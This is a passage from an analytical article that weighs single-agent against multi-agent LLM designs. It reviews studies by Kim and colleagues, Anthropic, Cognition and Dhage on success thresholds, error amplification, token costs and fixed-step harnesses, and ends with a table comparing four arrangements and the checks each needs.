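where $P$ is one agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the equation predicts that more agents will do harm.

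The more often an agent fails alone, the more failures other agents can fix, but coordination adds overhead however often it fails. On 20 software repairs, adding an orchestrator raised the success rate of the small model GPT-5 nano from 5% to 35% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%.

The exact threshold is much less certain than the reasoning behind it. The 0.040 could easily be zero, since its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 0.236 is significant at first ($p = 0.004$), but not once the analysis allows for the similarity of results from the same task set ($p = 0.105$). Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term that stays significant is one agent's success rate by itself, which shows only that groups also tend to do well where single agents do well.

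They also report that the threshold held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so a single agent with a low score may have been unlucky. In that case, at least one of the four groups would probably beat it even if dividing the work made no difference.

The table has exceptions on both sides of the 45% figure. Peers did better than one agent on the office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. An orchestrator made results worse at the command line, where one agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The 45% figure is therefore a poor cut-off, but it is a good reason to measure how well one agent does before building a group.

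### What the 17.2 counts

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. The first figure cannot mean 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, and 17.2 times that would be 918%.

Kim and colleagues use three different measures of error:

| Measure | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
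| Amplification in the traces | 17.2 times | 4.4 times |
| Factual error rate, compared with one agent | 4.6% higher | Lower |
| Failed tasks, compared with one agent | 1.18 times | 1.01 times |

The last row is calculated from the average success rates. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time, so they failed 63.0% of the tasks, and $0.630/0.534 \approx 1.18$.

The 4.6% comes from comparing factual error rates:

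$$\frac{E_{\text{group}} - E_{\text{one}}}{E_{\text{one}}} = 0.046$$

If one agent made factual errors in 20% of cases, agents working independently would make them in about 20.9%. In the groups whose agents could check each other's work, the error rate fell by an average of 22.7%.

The 17.2 instead measures the extra work that errors cause during a run, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in the traces. They give no formula, and their description of the measure is puzzling because it refers to failures of coordination between agents, but independent agents don't coordinate. Each arrangement has one value for all six task sets, so the 17.2 cannot show whether errors spread more in finance than in Minecraft. In the fitted equation, this kind of amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

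The evidence supports having someone compare the workers' results. Either the 4.6% or the 1.18 is the right figure for estimating how many more wrong answers to expect from independent agents.

### Can an equation choose the arrangement?

To judge the equation, Kim and colleagues predicted success rates for combinations that they had left out when fitting it. They report the fit as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

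where $y_i$ is an actual success rate, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average. A perfect equation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores about 0. This equation scored 0.373. A much simpler version, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, scored 0.360. The measures of messages, overhead and error amplification therefore added almost nothing.

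Yet the equation picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the combinations left out, while random choice would be right for 20%. Both results can be true, because the equation can rank the arrangements correctly even when its predicted rates are wrong. If it predicts 50% for an orchestrator and 40% for one agent, and the true rates are 70% and 65%, both predictions are far too low, but the orchestrator is still the right choice.

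The 87% applies to familiar kinds of task, since the equation was fitted to other results from the same six sets of tasks. On the web-search tasks, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid group would be best for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. Following that prediction with GPT-5.2 would have meant a success rate of 39%, compared with 45% for one agent. A company with a new kind of task will learn more from trying one agent and one or two groups on its own cases than from the equation.

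### What several agents can offer

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent plans the research and starts workers that search in parallel, each with its own context window. The workers send back condensed findings, and the lead agent writes the report. On Anthropic's internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 workers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to list every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and never found it.

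Searching in parallel also cut the time for complicated questions by up to 90%. But early versions were wasteful. Some started 50 workers for a simple question, and in another case two workers both investigated the supply chains of 2025 while a third studied the car industry's 2021 chip shortage. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each worker an objective, an output format and clear limits. Its prompts suggest one agent for simple facts and two to four workers for comparisons.

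The group used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many, so the group cost roughly 3.75 times as much as one agent. Dividing the work pays if

$$\Delta p \cdot V > \Delta C + \Delta H$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the increase in the success rate, $V$ is the value of a success, $\Delta C$ is the extra cost per job and $\Delta H$ is the expected extra harm from failures. Suppose one agent costs $0.20 per job and succeeds 60% of the time, while a group costs $0.75 and succeeds 70% of the time. If failures do no extra harm, the group is worth using only when a success is worth more than $5.50. If the group's mistakes also cost an average of $1 more per job, a success has to be worth more than $15.50. A market report could easily be worth that much, but a routine refund probably couldn't.

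Some of the benefit may come simply from using more tokens. On another web-search test, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with five kinds of group under the same total limit on thinking tokens. Each question required facts from several documents. With models from three families, the single agent did as well as the groups or better, unless its ability to use its context had deteriorated far enough.

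Dividing the work can help with large research jobs, because a single agent gains little from using more tokens once the material no longer fits in its context window. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan separately because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Several agents can read more than one agent could, provided that their summaries keep the important information.

Separate permissions are another reason to divide the work, and success rates don't measure their value. If the agent that reads customers' messages cannot send money, a misleading message cannot trigger a payment directly. If a shop can state the limit as a rule, such as no payments over $180, software can enforce it on a single agent. A second agent is more useful when the check requires judgement, such as deciding whether photographs show a manufacturing fault.

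### One agent writes, others advise

Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, argued that most developers should not build multi-agent systems. Walden Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and he published the piece a day before Anthropic described its research system. His main argument was that every action involves unstated decisions, for example about style or how to treat an unusual case. Two agents that write code in parallel make these decisions separately, so their results may not fit together. His argument gets support from the tests in which two coding agents succeeded about half as often as one.

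Yan (2026) revised this view in April in *Multi-Agents*, reporting good results when several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. In Cognition's main example, a separate agent reviews the code Devin writes. The reviewer finds an average of two faults in each set of changes, and about 58% of these faults are serious, such as security weaknesses.

The review works best when the reviewer has seen none of the earlier conversation. According to Yan, this is because models make worse decisions as their context fills up, and because a reviewer with a clean context can question instructions that the first agent accepted. Cognition's reviewer can also open the code and look up whatever it needs, whereas the policy agent in the refund workflow had only the form. Before acting on the reviewer's findings, Devin compares them with the user's instructions.

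The figures show that the reviewer finds real problems, but Yan does not compare it with Devin rechecking its own work or say how many of the reviewer's reports were false alarms.

Cognition also has a managing agent that divides large projects among other copies of Devin. This agent tended to give overly detailed instructions about code it had little context on, and wrote as if the other agents had the same context. Yan thinks loosely organised swarms of agents that negotiate with each other are mostly a distraction. He points out that the famous demonstrations of large groups, such as building a web browser, had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

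Anthropic has also become more cautious since 2025. In January 2026, it warned that groups of agents typically use 3 to 10 times more tokens and that most teams don't need such groups, according to *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026). *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (panicdev, 2026), a Korean review of the same guidance, quotes a passage about teams that spent months building elaborate groups, then got equivalent results from one agent with better prompts. In October 2026, Anthropic published advice on folding workers back into the main agent, which it says can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. The single agent receives extra instructions and tools only when it needs them.

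Both companies sell agents, and neither has published enough data for others to check its figures. But Anthropic advises its customers to use fewer agents, which would normally mean selling them fewer tokens, so that advice is more credible than a sales claim. The two companies also agree on much, including that agents that search or review are easier to combine than agents that change the same thing.

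### Fixing the steps in advance

If a company already knows the right steps, it can have software enforce them. Saransh Dhage tested such software in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (August 2026). A single agent did two small invented jobs, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses by keyword. Dhage ran each job 100 times per condition with two fairly small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B.

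The software fixed the order of four steps: load the data, validate it, calculate or classify, and report. It allowed one tool at each step, checked the form of each result and stopped the run after a limited number of failed attempts. A later version also made the agent submit its plan as a list of steps and tools. If the plan didn't match the fixed order, the agent had to correct it before using any tool.

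The table shows the share of runs whose whole trace matched the most common one.

| Job and model | No layer | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixing the steps alone unexpectedly made the contract runs less alike. Dhage traced the problem to the wording of the plans. The strict comparison counted two traces as different if one plan contained "load_document" and the other "Load Document". In successful runs, the tools, steps and results already varied very little.

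The rise from 38% to 100% in the final column comes mostly from removing differences in wording, so it is weak evidence about the agent's actions. Once a plan passed the check, the software logged a standard version of it in place of the model's own words. Task success had little room to improve, since it was already at least 97% without the checked plan and reached 98% to 100% with it. In the two runs that still failed, Qwen had not called the required tool.

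The full version of the layer used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than no layer. With it, Qwen finished 14% to 25% faster, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, probably because its plans needed correcting more often.

The test is modest evidence for fixing known steps in advance, because ordinary software could have done both jobs without a language model and Dhage did not test several agents. For refunds, such a layer could guarantee that the shop looks up earlier payments and credits, then gets an approval, then sends money. But if the designer forgot the credit lookup, the layer could lead the shop to pay $240 every time.

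### Choosing among four arrangements

Reid and colleagues note that agents work best where software can check the output and errors appear quickly, as in programming. They do worse in areas such as law, where checking takes a qualified person, and in long-term planning, where early mistakes affect everything that follows. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't remove the need for expert checking, and it gives the checker more to read.

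| Arrangement | Suitable tasks | Main risk | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Steps that depend on each other, with material that fits in one context window | It overlooks something in a long history, or misuses broad permissions | Software limits on its actions; a review by someone who can open the sources |
| Fixed workflow | Familiar cases with a known order of steps | It repeats a design mistake on every run | Tests with unusual cases; comparison of the outcome with the original request |
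| Orchestrator with workers | Research that divides into separate parts, with one agent writing the result | A bad division or a false claim reaches every worker | Clear limits for each worker; sources kept with the summaries |
| Peer agents | Broad searches in which agents share findings but don't change the same records | They copy each other's errors or make conflicting changes | First answers given separately; software control of shared records; tests of the combined result |

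Experiments, mainly by Kim and colleagues, support the task types listed for one agent, an orchestrator and peers, though peers had only a small advantage in web searches. The entry for fixed workflows is based only on Dhage's two small jobs. The risks listed for orchestrators and peers also come from experiments, which used planted false claims and pairs of coding agents. The risks listed for one agent and for fixed workflows come from developers' accounts and from reasoning about cases like the grinder refund.

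The checks have the weakest support. Researchers have tested some of them, such as having a separate checker open the sources, but mostly in simulated workplaces and with few runs. Nobody in these studies compared all four arrangements, each with its recommended checks, on the same job.
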